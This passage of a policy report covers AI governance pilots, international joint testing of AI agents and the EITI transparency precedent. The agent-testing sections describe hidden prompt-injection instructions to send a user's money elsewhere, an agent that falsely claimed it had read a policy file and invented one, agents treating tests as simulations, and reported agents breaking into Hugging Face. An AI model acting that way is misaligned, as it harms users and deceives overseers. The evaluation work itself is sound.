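On 17 July 2020 AI HLEG presented the final version, the *Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI)*, as a document and an interactive web tool. It was easier to use than the draft, but it was intended for self-evaluation, so organisations had no duty to show their answers to anyone. Outsiders can't easily tell how many organisations completed it, or whether any of them changed a system as a result.

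Some participants had a commercial interest in the subject. 2021.AI, a company that works on AI governance, announced that it was one of the fifty selected (Munck, 2020, *The EU takes on Trustworthy AI with ALTAI*). Such a company can give expert comments, but it will find a long list easier to complete than a hospital or a small manufacturer will.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 then reduced the list's importance by turning several of its subjects into legal duties. Under the Act, providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, have to manage risks, control the quality of their data, keep records, make human oversight possible, and meet requirements on accuracy and cybersecurity. A company can still use the list to look for gaps, but completing it doesn't prove that the company complies with the law. For most systems that the Act doesn't class as high-risk, the guidelines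 remain largely voluntary.

The list may have helped officials and companies agree on what to ask before the law existed, but the 2019 trial should not be credited with the Act. The trial tested whether people could use the questions, and legislators had to decide separately which answers should be compulsory.

### Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot

Singapore tried having specialists test the product instead of asking the company to describe it. The AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit owned by the country's digital regulator, launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot in February 2025. The foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* reports that the pilot matched 17 organisations using generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. The participants came from Singapore and eight other places, and the 17 organisations covered ten industries.

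They tested complete applications, including an airport's virtual assistant, a tool that helps bank staff investigate money laundering, and a system that summarises medical reports. The Foundation had two reasons for this. First, a mistake that is tolerable in a customer service chatbot may be dangerous in a clinic. Second, a company connects the underlying model to its own data and software, and each connection can fail even if the model works well.

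The organisers recruited participants in February and March, the pairs carried out their tests in the spring, and the Foundation published its findings and 17 case studies on 29 May. AI Verify Foundation's *AI Assurance Roundtable* puts the total effort at "hundreds of hours". The figure is loose, but even 900 hours would average only about 53 per application. If it is roughly right, testing a chatbot may take no more time than completing a long questionnaire about it.

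The main lesson was that testing still needs people. EDB's *Initiative by IMDA, AI Verify Foundation tests AI accuracy, trustworthiness* reports that the organisers found human experts essential at every stage, from designing the tests to interpreting the results. Software can send a medical summariser a thousand reports overnight, but someone who understands medicine has to decide which omissions would harm a patient.

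The trial also led the regulator to consult on a voluntary Starter Kit for testing applications, which initially covered four risks: made-up answers, undesirable content, leaks of private data and deliberate attacks. In *What's next?*, the AI Verify Foundation planned to add the lessons to its open-source testing tools and keep matching companies with testers, possibly through an "assurance clinic". It had already recruited the first members of the next group.

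Singapore also hoped to help the market for AI testing grow, and the 16 testing firms had an interest in finding customers. Their finding that experts are indispensable is probably correct, but firms that sell expertise would be expected to reach that conclusion. The pilot would have been stronger if a second firm had repeated a few of the tests without seeing the first firm's results. Organisers could then have learned how much the results depended on who did the testing.

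### How the three trials compare

| Trial | Who volunteered | What followed | Who checks the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU assessment list, 2019 | More than 350 stakeholders, with fifty organisations interviewed | A revised list and a web tool | The organisation itself |
| Hiroshima questionnaire, 2024 and 2026 | 20 organisations from ten countries, then others from seven | An online form, later with questions suited to each role | The OECD, for completeness and working links only |
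| Singapore pilot, 2025 | 17 organisations using AI and 16 testing firms | A Starter Kit on four risks and a second group | Testing firms, for the application they tested |

In all three, the participants were volunteers with an interest in AI governance, so the organisers learned less about companies that would rather not answer. A form that Microsoft can complete in 60 pages may still be useless for getting information from a developer that wants to say as little as possible. Organisers could test the form by asking a few participants to answer as unhelpfully as they can without lying. The questions are too weak if those answers look as good as everyone else's.

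Singapore is the only one of the three where someone other than the company examined the product, but its method also covers the least. A tester can find out how often an airport assistant gives a traveller the wrong gate, but that won't show whether a developer would delay a dangerous model when a competitor was about to release one. Only people who can see the developer's internal decisions could judge that, and asking who has the authority to stop a release is a reasonable place to start.

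### Whether self-reporting is worth having

Critics argue that self-reporting rewards companies for writing well. If two developers test their models equally badly, the one with the better policy staff will produce the more impressive report. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) cites research showing that industry-led voluntary codes rarely produce real accountability, because companies without outside audits or penalties put speed ahead of reducing risk. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, a campaign group that supports the Hiroshima process, has urged G7 leaders to turn the process's principles into enforceable law (CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process*).

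The first round of Hiroshima reports partly supports the critics. Bogen and colleagues found that companies under the heaviest public scrutiny sometimes gave less specific answers than smaller ones, even though they had the staff to answer in detail. These companies could refer readers to their own policies and remain vague about how they applied them.

Defenders reply that even imperfect reports create a record that others can check. OECD's *From black box AI to operational AI transparency* argues that voluntary disclosures can build up evidence that policymakers can compare and reuse. For example, researchers would not have known that xAI had dropped the cyberattack thresholds from its safety framework if the company had not published the earlier draft. OpenAI has one Hiroshima report from before its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 and one from after, so researchers can compare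 what the company wrote about security in each with what investigators found.

Each side is right about some questions. A company's answer to "Do you have an incident process?" is hard to disprove, but a journalist or regulator may be able to contradict its answer to "On what date did you last report an incident to someone outside the company?" The reply therefore works only if the form asks for facts that somebody else could know, and much of the first Hiroshima form didn't.

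Somebody also has to check the answers. The OECD confirms that an organisation is eligible, has answered every question and has supplied working links, but it doesn't assess the substance of the answers. It can remove an organisation whose answers are inaccurate or whose conduct contradicts them, but the rules don't make anyone responsible for looking for such cases.

Checking every answer would be expensive, but a sample could deter false ones. Suppose three of a company's 39 answers are false and an auditor checks ten chosen at random. The chance of missing all three is:

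(29 × 28 × 27) ÷ (39 × 38 × 37) ≈ 0.40

The auditor would therefore find at least one false answer about 60% of the time, or about 35% of the time if they checked only five answers. This calculation assumes that the auditor can recognise a false answer from the evidence, which won't be true of vague answers. The external auditors that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have promised the White House could check ten of each company's Hiroshima answers every year and publish the results.

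When Ema and colleagues showed a sample ranking of the reports to companies and officials in Tokyo in June 2025, some objected strongly. They feared that simple scores would discourage companies from taking part, or lead them to write their reports to score well. Ema and colleagues agreed, and recommended giving companies credit for the openness they show by reporting. The risk is real, because a company that admits to a weakness could rank below one that hides it.

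But the scheme was supposed to make companies' practices comparable, and buyers who compare suppliers will rank them whether or not the OECD approves. Outside researchers already do. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores 13 AI companies on what they disclose. Six of them (Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI) didn't supply the report the researchers asked for, so the researchers gathered the information themselves. Companies can't avoid comparison by declining to report, although a score based on public documents depends on what they choose to publish.

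The OECD could publish a few of the companies' answers side by side without ranking the companies overall. These could include whether an outside organisation tested a company's latest model before release, which one, and how many days it had for testing. A company that admitted to having no outside test would look worse on that question without losing marks on everything else. Its customers could then ask the named testers whether the other companies' answers were true.

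## Test AI models jointly across countries

Two honest testers can give the same model different scores if, for example, one asks questions in English and the other in Korean, or one allows the model ten attempts and the other only one. A developer could then quote whichever result it preferred, and a regulator in one country couldn't safely rely on a test from another. Since 2024, a network of government AI safety institutes has been running the same tests on the same models to find what causes these differences.

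### The network and its first two exercises

The United States launched the network in San Francisco in November 2024, six months after the Seoul statement that led to it. It has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

At the launch, the members had results ready from a first joint test, led by American, British and Singaporean specialists. They tested one openly available model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, on its academic knowledge, its ability to answer from a supplied text without inventing facts, and its handling of several languages. The exercise was small, and the institutes mainly learned how hard it is to run the same test twice.

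Singapore led the second exercise, which the network presented in Paris in February 2025. Participants gave two open-weight models more than 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages and checked whether the models refused harmful requests. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. Another AI model, called a judge, graded the answers, and people checked its grades.

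Both exercises changed how the institutes worked. They showed that small changes in method can greatly change the results, according to *International joint testing exercise*, a summary by Britain's AI Security Institute. After the second exercise, participants asked the organisers to keep the judge's grades off the sheet where people recorded their own, because seeing a grade first could influence them. The organisers did so in the third exercise and added a second judge.

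### AI agents, fraud and leaked data

The network published its third exercise in Vancouver on 17 July 2025 (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise*, 2025). It tested AI agents, which use tools such as email and web browsers to carry out multi-step tasks. Nine of the ten members took part. The United States did not, although its institute had written the version of one hacking test that the others used.

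The full report, *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), covers two strands of work. Singapore led the first, on fraud and the leakage of sensitive information. The participants gave two agents 156 tasks in each of nine languages: English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. Model A was larger and closed, and Model B was smaller and openly available.

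The tasks came in three kinds:

- Harmful requests, such as creating a fake identity. The agent passed if it refused outright.
- Harmless requests with a trap, such as reading a file that contained a hidden instruction to send the user's money to someone else. The agent passed if the hidden instruction failed.
- Harmless requests that needed care, such as posting a list of tweets when one of them contained a password. The agent passed if it left out the password or asked the user what to do.

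The members divided the work by language and interest. Singapore ran the tests with its own software and sent the results to the others, who each marked the results in one to three languages. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks. France also supplied tasks, tried another model and tested simpler instructions for the judges. Korea varied the models' size and settings, and worked with Australia and Japan to check Singapore's marking of the English results.

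Model A passed about 46% of the tasks on average, ranging from 33% to 57% across languages. Model B passed about 23%, ranging from 14% to 35%. In the second exercise, the best results had reached about 99%. Seah and colleagues caution that the models and subjects had changed, but they think the drop may mean that agents are harder to keep safe than chatbots.

An agent could fail a task without doing anything harmful, so the low pass rates don't mean that Model A acted harmfully in the other 54% of cases. An agent also failed if it refused a harmless request or, in the third kind of task, if it couldn't work the tools. Execution failures occurred in around 30% of the harmless tasks in English. Tasks that the markers couldn't assess also stayed in the total, which lowered the pass rate further. The results therefore partly reflected incompetence, and a more capable agent could score better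 without being more careful.

Comparisons between languages need similar care. English did slightly better overall, at about 40%, but only because of Model A. With 156 tasks, a pass rate of 46% has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points either way, and the organisers ran each combination of model and language only once. Translation also added errors. If a translator changed a person's name in the task but not in the tool's code, the agent could search for a name that the tool didn't contain.

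Some agents also identified the situation as artificial. One agent invented personal details for a US social security application and then advised the user to use "such simulations responsibly and ethically". An agent that treats a task as a simulation may behave differently with real data, so the organisers recommended more realistic tools.

### Where the automated judges went wrong

Human marking is slow, especially in nine languages, so the institutes wanted to know whether AI judges could replace it. They used two judges, a large closed model and a smaller open one whose developer claimed support only for English.

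The larger judge disagreed with the human markers on about 23% of tasks on average, with rates from 15% to 36% depending on the language. The smaller judge disagreed on about 28%, with rates from 23% to 41%. Disagreement was generally highest for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

Those averages are worse than they may sound. The two agents together passed only about 35% of the tasks, so a judge that marked every task as a fail would have disagreed with people on roughly 35%, or slightly more because the comparison left out tasks that people couldn't assess. The better judge's disagreement rate was only about 12 points lower than that.

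The judges' mistakes had several causes. In one task, an agent moved money from stolen accounts to a personal one, and both judges treated the request as harmless. In other tasks, an agent began to carry out a harmful request and then paused to ask a question. People marked this as a fail because the agent had partly complied, while some judges passed it because the agent hadn't finished. One judge recognised that an agent had started a harmful task but still recorded an "outright refusal".

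Judges were usually more lenient than people, which is the more dangerous error in a safety test. If the larger judge had been too lenient every time it disagreed with people, it could have reported a pass rate of 69% for an agent that people scored at 46%. An institute can't correct for this by subtracting a fixed amount, because both judges were stricter than the human markers for Mandarin Chinese.

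Human markers aren't a perfect standard either. They disagreed about whether an agent should send a patient's details to a doctor without removing the name, and some avoided hard cases by marking them as impossible to assess. The organisers concluded that testers should agree on how to treat such cases before marking begins, which would help both human and automated marking.

### Tests of hacking ability

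Britain led the second strand, on how much a tester's choices affect an agent's score in cybersecurity. Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office tested two open models, E and F, on hacking puzzles from two public sets, with 40 difficult ones from Cybench and 79 mostly easier ones from Intercode. Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped to analyse the results.

All three institutes first ran the puzzles with the same settings to confirm that their systems matched. Each then changed one thing at a time, such as the agent's instructions, its tools or the limit on how much text it could process.

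Most of these changes made little difference. The choice between Cybench and Intercode affected the success rate far more than anything the testers adjusted. A developer can therefore lower or raise a reported hacking score just by choosing harder or easier puzzles.

The text limit shows why the institutes needed to experiment. Doubling it from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (words or parts of words) produced almost no extra successes, because Model E was mostly repeating itself. Model E had run into the limit about 81% of the time on the Cybench puzzles it failed, which might have suggested that it needed more room. UK AISI warns that more capable models may use the extra room well, so testers should find the right limit again for each generation.

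The number of attempts mattered more. In ten attempts at each of the 79 Intercode puzzles, Model F solved 45 of them on some attempts but not others, and Model E did the same with 39. If a tester had tried each puzzle only once, luck could have decided whether about half of them counted as solved. The uncertainty in the overall score fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off, so five may have been enough. By that standard, one run per language in the fraud strand was not enough.

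The test computers also had faults. The models ran into missing files or similar problems in 13–40% of the tasks they failed. They could still have solved those tasks another way, but the faults may have made them look less capable than they are. Underestimating a model is especially worrying for an institute that wants to know how dangerous it is.

The published accounts disagree about how temperature, a setting that makes output more random, affected two of the models. Seah and colleagues report that Model E did worse when the testers raised it and that Model F hardly changed. UK AISI's summary swaps the two models. Seah and colleagues repeat their version in several places in the full report and support it with charts, so the summary is probably wrong. Because the network hid the models' names, outsiders can't easily rerun the test to check.

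### One test, run in Korea and Singapore

The Korean and Singaporean institutes then tried to fix some of these problems on a smaller scale. They tested whether agents leak private data during ordinary office work when nobody is attacking them (Singapore AISI, *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks*, 19 January 2026). For example, one agent had to set up accounts for new employees, and another had to handle refunds.

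Each institute ran three models through the same 11 scenarios ten times, 660 runs in total. They made simulated copies of real software and replaced obviously fake addresses such as bob@example.com, because agents in the earlier exercise had tended to recognise them as fake. In some scenarios, another AI model played the customer.

They also gave the judge much more specific questions. For example, the judge had to decide whether any email contained an API key (a password-like code), rather than whether an agent had disclosed "sensitive information". Every task had 5 to 15 such conditions, some for correctness and some for safety.

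| Share of runs or conditions | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully safe runs, Singapore | 57% | 36% | 14% |
| Fully safe runs, Korea | 35% | 14% | 3% |
| Fully safe and correct runs, Singapore | 39% | 14% | 2% |
| Fully safe and correct runs, Korea | 8% | 3% | 0% |
| Safety conditions that never applied, Singapore | 4.5% | 12% | 26% |
| Safety conditions that never applied, Korea | 16% | 18% | 82% |

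The institutes agreed on which model was best and which was worst, but their scores were far apart. A hospital that required an agent to be fully safe in at least half its runs would have bought Model A on Singapore's results and rejected it on Korea's. The institutes attribute the gap to differences in their test set-ups and in the software around each model. Several things differed at once, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. Korea could find out by rerunning the scenarios on Singapore's system and then restoring its own components one by one.

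Until someone does this, a pass mark from one country is of little use in another, but rankings may be more useful. A buyer could reasonably use either institute's results to choose between Models A and C.

The last two rows of the table address a problem from the earlier exercise. An agent that never manages to send an email can't leak anything in one, so a careless marker might call it safe. The two institutes exclude such conditions. In Korea, 82% of the safety conditions for Model C never applied because the model had failed at an earlier step, so its safety score is very weak evidence of how it would treat private data if it worked.

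People checked a tenth of the runs. They disagreed with the judge on 18% of safety marks in each country, compared with 6% of correctness marks in Singapore and 7% in Korea. The more specific questions may have helped, but the tasks and the judge had changed too. In one common new mistake, the judge marked an agent as unsafe for reading private data that it never passed on.

One failure would have been hard to find from the scores alone. An agent couldn't open the file containing the company's rules on sharing data. It reported that it had read the file, but it made up a policy and followed that instead. Testers who check only whether the agent broke a rule could miss that it had invented the rule.

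### From exercises to written guidance

The members met in San Diego in December 2025, where the US institute was the host. They renamed the network and gave Britain the job of coordinating it. In February 2026 they published what they had agreed, which UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists as eight points. Testers should:

- Decide what a test is for before running it
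- Describe their methods well enough for others to repeat them
- Match the test to its purpose, whether that is a model's best performance or its normal behaviour
- Check the quality of their results, for example by reading transcripts
- Report each test separately
- Make the main findings understandable to non-specialists
- State how uncertain the results are
- Consider different languages and cultures

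Few testers would object to any of these principles, which on their own have the same weaknesses as the summit texts. But this time the members also assigned the next task to Britain, which agreed to lead work on detailed guidance later in the year. The network finished its first document that July, when it met in Seoul.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) is for outside organisations that test models for businesses and governments. It covers existing automated tests, mostly sets of questions, and advises testers to run each question several times, keep complete records, look for signs that a model has cheated, and compare a sample of an AI judge's marks with human ones. The exercises had run into most of these issues.

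Testers often adjust their prompts until a model does well, then report its score on the same questions they used to make the adjustments. The score is then too high, as it would be for a student who had practised on the exam paper. The network calls this mistake among the most common and consequential. To avoid it, the network recommends dividing the questions into a handful for exploring, 70–80% for adjusting the prompts, and 20–30% that nobody looks at until the final test.

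In a small test, this split leaves few questions for the final result. A tester with 100 questions might keep 25 for the end. If the model answers 80% of those correctly, the margin of error is about 16 percentage points either way. The network notes that the split is only a starting point and that the number of questions in each group matters more.

It's harder to say how much the exercises contributed to the guidance. The network says it drew on its members' work, but it most often cites a draft by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses the American institute. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) likewise presents the February consensus as reflecting much of the American institute's work. The members might have written similar advice without the joint tests, but the exercises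 did give them evidence for it, especially on how unreliable AI judges are.

The guidance also doesn't cover testing AI agents, the subject of the largest exercise. It refers testers to other publications for that, although it appeared in the same month that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) lists other omissions, including attempts to break a model's safeguards and tests of how likely a model is to misbehave. It also leaves out how to interpret results, so a tester can follow every instruction and still not know which scores are cause for concern.

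The network began with question sets because it expects new testing organisations to run them first. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), members plan to give agents particular attention in later guidance.

### What the members haven't settled

In February the members had also listed five questions on which they lacked an answer. Three institutes took up one each.

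Singapore asked how to test a complete product as well as the model inside it, which its Global AI Assurance Pilot had already tried. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) gives a way to decide what counts as good enough, which the joint guidance lacks. The tester can name failures that are unacceptable however rarely they occur, and compare the product on everything else with its previous version or with a person doing the same job. The product's owner would then fix any unacceptable failure and test again, however good the average score was.

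Canada's institute asked what testers should publish. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), recommends openness unless there is a specific reason for secrecy. It advises testers to withhold instructions for making weapons, methods for defeating safeguards, and some test questions, so that developers can't train their models on all of them. Testers can give sensitive details to governments or the developer and a general description to the public.

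Canada's institute also wants testers to state which model they tested and with what settings. The report on the network's third exercise doesn't meet that standard because it labels the models only A to F. Anonymity was defensible because the purpose was to improve methods, and it may have made bad results easier to publish. But a hospital buying an AI agent can't tell from the report which results apply to that agent.

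According to UK AISI's summary, France's institute, INESIA, advised testers with little money to start by asking what decision the test will inform, for whom, and which results would change what happens next. Answering these questions is also the first step in designing any pilot. The joint exercises would have benefited from this advice. They specified the participants, tasks and deadlines, but their stated purpose was to learn about methods in general. No minister or regulator had said beforehand what they would do if, for example, AI judges disagreed with people on more than a fifth of the tasks.

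The EU's AI Office contributed a post to the same series. The members still haven't agreed on how flexible a standard report template should be, although the Canadian institute favours leaving some room for different kinds of test.

### Whether any of this binds a developer

The network's guidance is advisory, and nothing it has published obliges a company to submit a model, a regulator to accept a result or anyone to delay a release. No developer appears to have changed a release because of a joint exercise. The exercises were very unlikely to have that effect, because the first two used openly available models and the third published its results without naming the models.

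Governments test some models before release, but under separate arrangements. ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing* reports that Microsoft, Google and xAI agreed in May 2026 to give models to the American and British institutes. Microsoft planned to use the network only to share priorities and methods. The American government's framework for testing models' hacking abilities is also voluntary, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, August 2026).

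Membership in the network doesn't guarantee access to models, even though Britain coordinates it and the United States belongs to it. In September 2026 the British institute disclosed that nobody outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. The White House had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until it had reviewed them. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports that by October the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, accepted that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

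Joint testing is most likely to gain binding force through European law. The European Commission's *New paper in Science* (2026) confirms that the AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. The code of practice that explains this duty calls for tests that are reproducible and reflect real conditions, and the network has been working on both problems. Tech Policy Press' *The EU's Real AI Leverage* argues that formal standards for comparing results between countries lag behind the testing methods. The Commission's AI Office took part in the exercises, so it could ask a provider whose evidence rests on an AI judge to show how often people agreed with the judge. The duty would still come from the Act, and other network members would have to pass their own laws to impose a similar one.

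The shared methods are still an achievement. Nine members ran the same tests in nine languages, found faults in their own procedures and corrected several of them in later rounds. The Singaporean institute has published the tasks and testing software from its work with Korea, so others can use them. If G7 ministers pursue the common assessment methods that Jiji Press reported in October, they won't need to start from scratch, because the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Japan, France and the EU all belong to the network.

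### Two readings of the change of name

The network changed its name from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Critics can fairly read this as a retreat. The United States had already removed "safety" from the name of its institute in 2025, and in May 2026 it did the same to a group of more than 280 organisations that advise it. MeriTalk's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Seeks New Members* (2026) reports that the group will concentrate on measurement, innovation and adoption. NIST says the American institute's aims in the international network are to promote innovation, reflect American values and counter authoritarian influence, and that the institute will advocate for US interests.

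Other members have also changed their emphasis. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* rightly presents public trust as vital to the adoption of AI, but an institute whose main purpose is adoption may be slower to publish a result that would deter customers. The first guidance also omits tests of safeguards and of models' tendency to misbehave, which are central to safety.

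The more favourable reading is that the members chose work they could do together. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* describes the change as an emphasis on rigorous, comparable methods. The members disagree about what governments should do with test results. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Australia, Canada, Singapore and the European Commission backed the September 2026 call for mandatory testing before release, but the United States, the United Kingdom, France and Japan didn't. A network that had to decide which models were safe enough to release would probably have split in the same way, but all ten members could agree that an AI judge's scores should be checked.

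Most of the leading developers are in the United States, and the new focus may also have helped to keep the country involved. The United States did not take part in the third exercise, but it hosted the San Diego meeting five months later and supplied much of the basis for the guidance.

The second reading fits the network's work better. The exercises were about methods from the start, and the network had no power over releases. But the public could tell from the old name that governments expected these institutes to deal with danger, and members can more easily leave out dangerous subjects under the new one. The next guidance will be better evidence than the name. If the members write down how to test whether agents escape their limits and whether safeguards hold, dropping the word "safety" will matter little.

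## Decide whether to adopt, extend or stop

The joint tests changed how AI safety institutes work, but no government had said beforehand which results would lead it to act. When a pilot ends, ministers have to choose whether to adopt what it tried, extend the trial or stop. They often learn less from the results than they wanted to. For example, they may learn that forty companies filled in an incident form, but not whether the form makes AI less dangerous.

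### Five steps from activity to reduced harm

A simple scale helps ministers see how much a pilot has proved.

| Step | What has happened | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | People met, trained or ran a trial | Dates, attendance lists and logs |
| Product | The group finished what it had to deliver | The document or tool itself, open to inspection by outsiders |
| Adoption | Organisations use the product | A list of users, set against everyone who could use it |
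| Changed behaviour | Users do something they otherwise wouldn't have done | Records from before and after, and the same records for similar organisations that don't use the product |
| Reduced harm | The harm happens less often or does less damage | Several years of data from someone other than the participants, with a comparison group |

For the nine governments' incident form, the officials' meetings are activity and the finished form is a product. If 30 of the 45 developers in those countries file reports, the form has been adopted. If these developers cut the time they take to fix a fault that caused an incident from 25 days to 10, while developers elsewhere still take 25, that would be good evidence of changed behaviour. Reduced harm would mean that AI systems damage fewer hospitals and banks.

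Success at one step doesn't guarantee success at the next. The safety institutes have produced guidance on evaluations, but it could go unread. Only nine of APEC's 21 economies have adopted its privacy rules. Compliance scores for G7 and G20 governments may overstate how much behaviour has changed, because they also count things a government was already doing.

It is very hard to show that a reporting form has reduced harm when the harm is rare. Suppose serious AI incidents happen at random, twice a year on average, and the form cuts the average to one. A year with at most one incident would seem to confirm the improvement, but there is about a 41% chance of such a year even if the form has no effect (e⁻² × (1 + 2) ≈ 0.41). Over five years, the governments would expect ten incidents without the form and five with it. If the form had no effect, they would still have a 7% chance of seeing five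 or fewer. A reporting form also reveals incidents that would otherwise go unrecorded, so the recorded number may rise while the real number falls.

Ministers therefore can't sensibly demand proof of reduced harm from a six-week pilot. They can adopt a practice on evidence that it changed behaviour if they have separate reasons to think the behaviour matters, as they do with fixing faults sooner. But they shouldn't then announce that the pilot made AI safer.

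### The decisions open at the end

If the pilot met the success rule ministers set beforehand, they should normally adopt what it tried, preferably with a date for review. If it failed for a reason the organisers can identify, such as an ambiguous question, they can correct the fault and repeat that part.

An extension makes sense only if somebody can name a further result that would change the decision. Even then, waiting costs money. Suppose the ministers are 80% sure that the form works and believe that another six months would settle the question. They estimate that adopting a bad form would waste $10 million of effort and that delaying a good one that long would cost $3 million.

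- Expected loss from adopting now: 0.2 × $10 million = $2 million
- Expected loss from extending: 0.8 × $3 million = $2.4 million

They should adopt now. If they were only 70% sure, the expected loss would be $3 million from adopting and $2.1 million from extending, so an extension would be worth it. The two options break even at about 77%. This assumes the extension would settle the question, and it is worth less if it might not. Nobody will know the costs precisely, but writing down a guess makes it harder to overlook what another six months would cost.

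Officials find stopping harder because someone usually has to admit that a minister's project failed. They can make it easier by saving the useful parts, such as a contact list or a set of test cases, and by publishing why the project stopped so that another group doesn't repeat the work.

Testing can continue after a practice has been adopted. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), on which Canada's prime minister wanted to model an AI safety board, gives an example in its *G20 Roadmap for Enhancing Cross-border Payments* (2025). In 2019 Australia's competition regulator issued voluntary guidance on how companies should display the price of sending money abroad. By 2022 all 15 major providers followed it. The regulator still surveyed customers and ran a randomised trial of how different price layouts affected their choices. In October 2024 it revised the guidance so that online calculators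 apply fees in the same way. To learn whether customers now get a better deal, it would still have to compare what they pay before and after the revision.

### The Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative

The Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative (EITI) went from general principles to rules with outside checks and penalties, and it is old enough for researchers to study its results. It covers what oil, gas and mining companies pay governments. When citizens don't know how much their government receives, officials can steal some of the money with little risk.

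British prime minister Tony Blair announced the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative (EITI) in Johannesburg in 2002, according to UK EITI's *What is EITI?*. Governments, companies and campaigners agreed on its principles at Lancaster House in London in June 2003, and these still appear at the front of its rules (EITI, 2023). The first principle is a shared belief that the prudent use of natural resource wealth should drive sustainable growth. It does not commit anyone to publish information.

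Azerbaijan, Ghana, Kyrgyzstan and Nigeria were among the first countries to try the idea. Companies state what they paid the government, the government states what it received, and an independent administrator compares the two. If companies report $510 million and the government reports $480 million, somebody has to explain the $30 million difference. The two sides may have used different accounting dates, or an official may have stolen the money.

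A second London conference in 2005 drew on this experience to agree on six criteria. Countries had to regularly publish all significant payments and revenues, have them independently audited, and have an administrator compare the payments with the revenues. They also had to include state-owned companies, involve civil society, and adopt a public work plan with a timetable.

The criteria did not settle who would decide whether a country met them. An international advisory group answered this in its report, EITI (2006), which came with a validation guide and divided countries into two categories. A "candidate" had committed itself, begun working with companies and civil society, appointed an individual to lead the work and written a plan. Countries therefore had to name a lead to enter, a step few AI working groups have managed. A "compliant" country had fully implemented the rules and published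 a report that met them. Azerbaijan became the first compliant country in 2009.

A country could publish accurate revenue figures while keeping its contracts secret, so in 2013 the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative (EITI) replaced its earlier rules with a broader EITI Standard. EITI (2016), a later version of the Standard, covers the award of contracts and licences, production, revenue, and how governments share out and spend the money. It also includes sections on deadlines and suspension. EITI (2019) describes validation as an impartial assessment of a country's progress.

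Under the graded system, according to the Natural Resource Governance Institute (NRGI), a committee reviewed the validator's report and made a recommendation, and the initiative's board made the final decision. The board judged a country's progress on each requirement as satisfactory, meaningful, inadequate or absent. Compliant countries went through validation every three years.

The board can also suspend a country that publishes late. FIDH's *The Executive Industry Transparency Initiative (EITI)* gives the example of data for 2018, which countries had to publish by the end of 2020. If a suspended country publishes within six months of the deadline, the board lifts the suspension. If the suspension lasts more than a year, the board removes the country from the initiative. The board may also suspend a government that plainly ignores a significant part of the principles or requirements.

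These penalties work only on governments that want to stay. In March 2017 the board suspended Azerbaijan for restricting civil society, and Azerbaijan left the next day. The deadline is also generous. In the 2018 example, citizens could wait almost three years to learn about a payment made in January, and the minister who received it might have left office by then.

Still, 55 countries now take part. The organisers took two years to move from principles to criteria, another year to reach validation and about seven more to reach the full standard. At each stage, they dealt with a weakness that the previous one had exposed.

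### What studies found about disclosure and corruption

The initiative has done well on the first three steps of the scale. In *Has the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative been a success?*, Rustad, Le Billon and Lujala (2017) grouped its goals and compared them with existing evaluations. They found that it had become a recognised organisation, helped establish transparency as an international norm and set standards for reporting. They found less success in enabling the public to hold governments to account, and no clear evidence that it had improved development.

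Some evidence suggests that the EITI changed behaviour beyond the publication of reports. Nigeria's national EITI body reported that its audits for 1999–2008 had identified about $9.8 billion owed to the government, and that the government had recovered about $2.4 billion of it. However, the body was reporting on its own work, about three-quarters of the money owed was still outstanding, and ordinary tax inspectors might eventually have found some of the debt.

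Studies of corruption itself disagree. *Energy Governance, Transnational Rules, and the Resource Curse* (Sovacool, Walter and colleagues, 2016) examined the first 16 countries to become compliant, using data from 1996 to 2014. On most measures of governance and development, these countries did no better during compliance than before it, and they didn't outperform other countries. The paper gives four possible reasons: the initiative had a limited mandate, participation was voluntary, some stakeholders resisted it, and it depended on a strong civil society.

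Papyrakis, Rieger and Gilberthorpe (2017) reached a more favourable result in *Corruption and the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative*. Corruption tends to worsen over time in mineral-rich countries, and they found that membership offered some protection against this. A member with the same level of corruption as ten years earlier could therefore still count as a modest success, because corruption would otherwise have risen.

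Neither study can establish whether joining the EITI reduces corruption. Governments choose whether to join, and those already planning reforms may be more likely to do so, while others may join mainly to please foreign lenders. Researchers also rarely observe bribes directly, so they rely on indices of how corrupt people and experts think a country is. If an EITI report exposes a scandal, those ratings may get worse because of the disclosure. Similarly, a count of AI incidents would rise after companies started reporting them.

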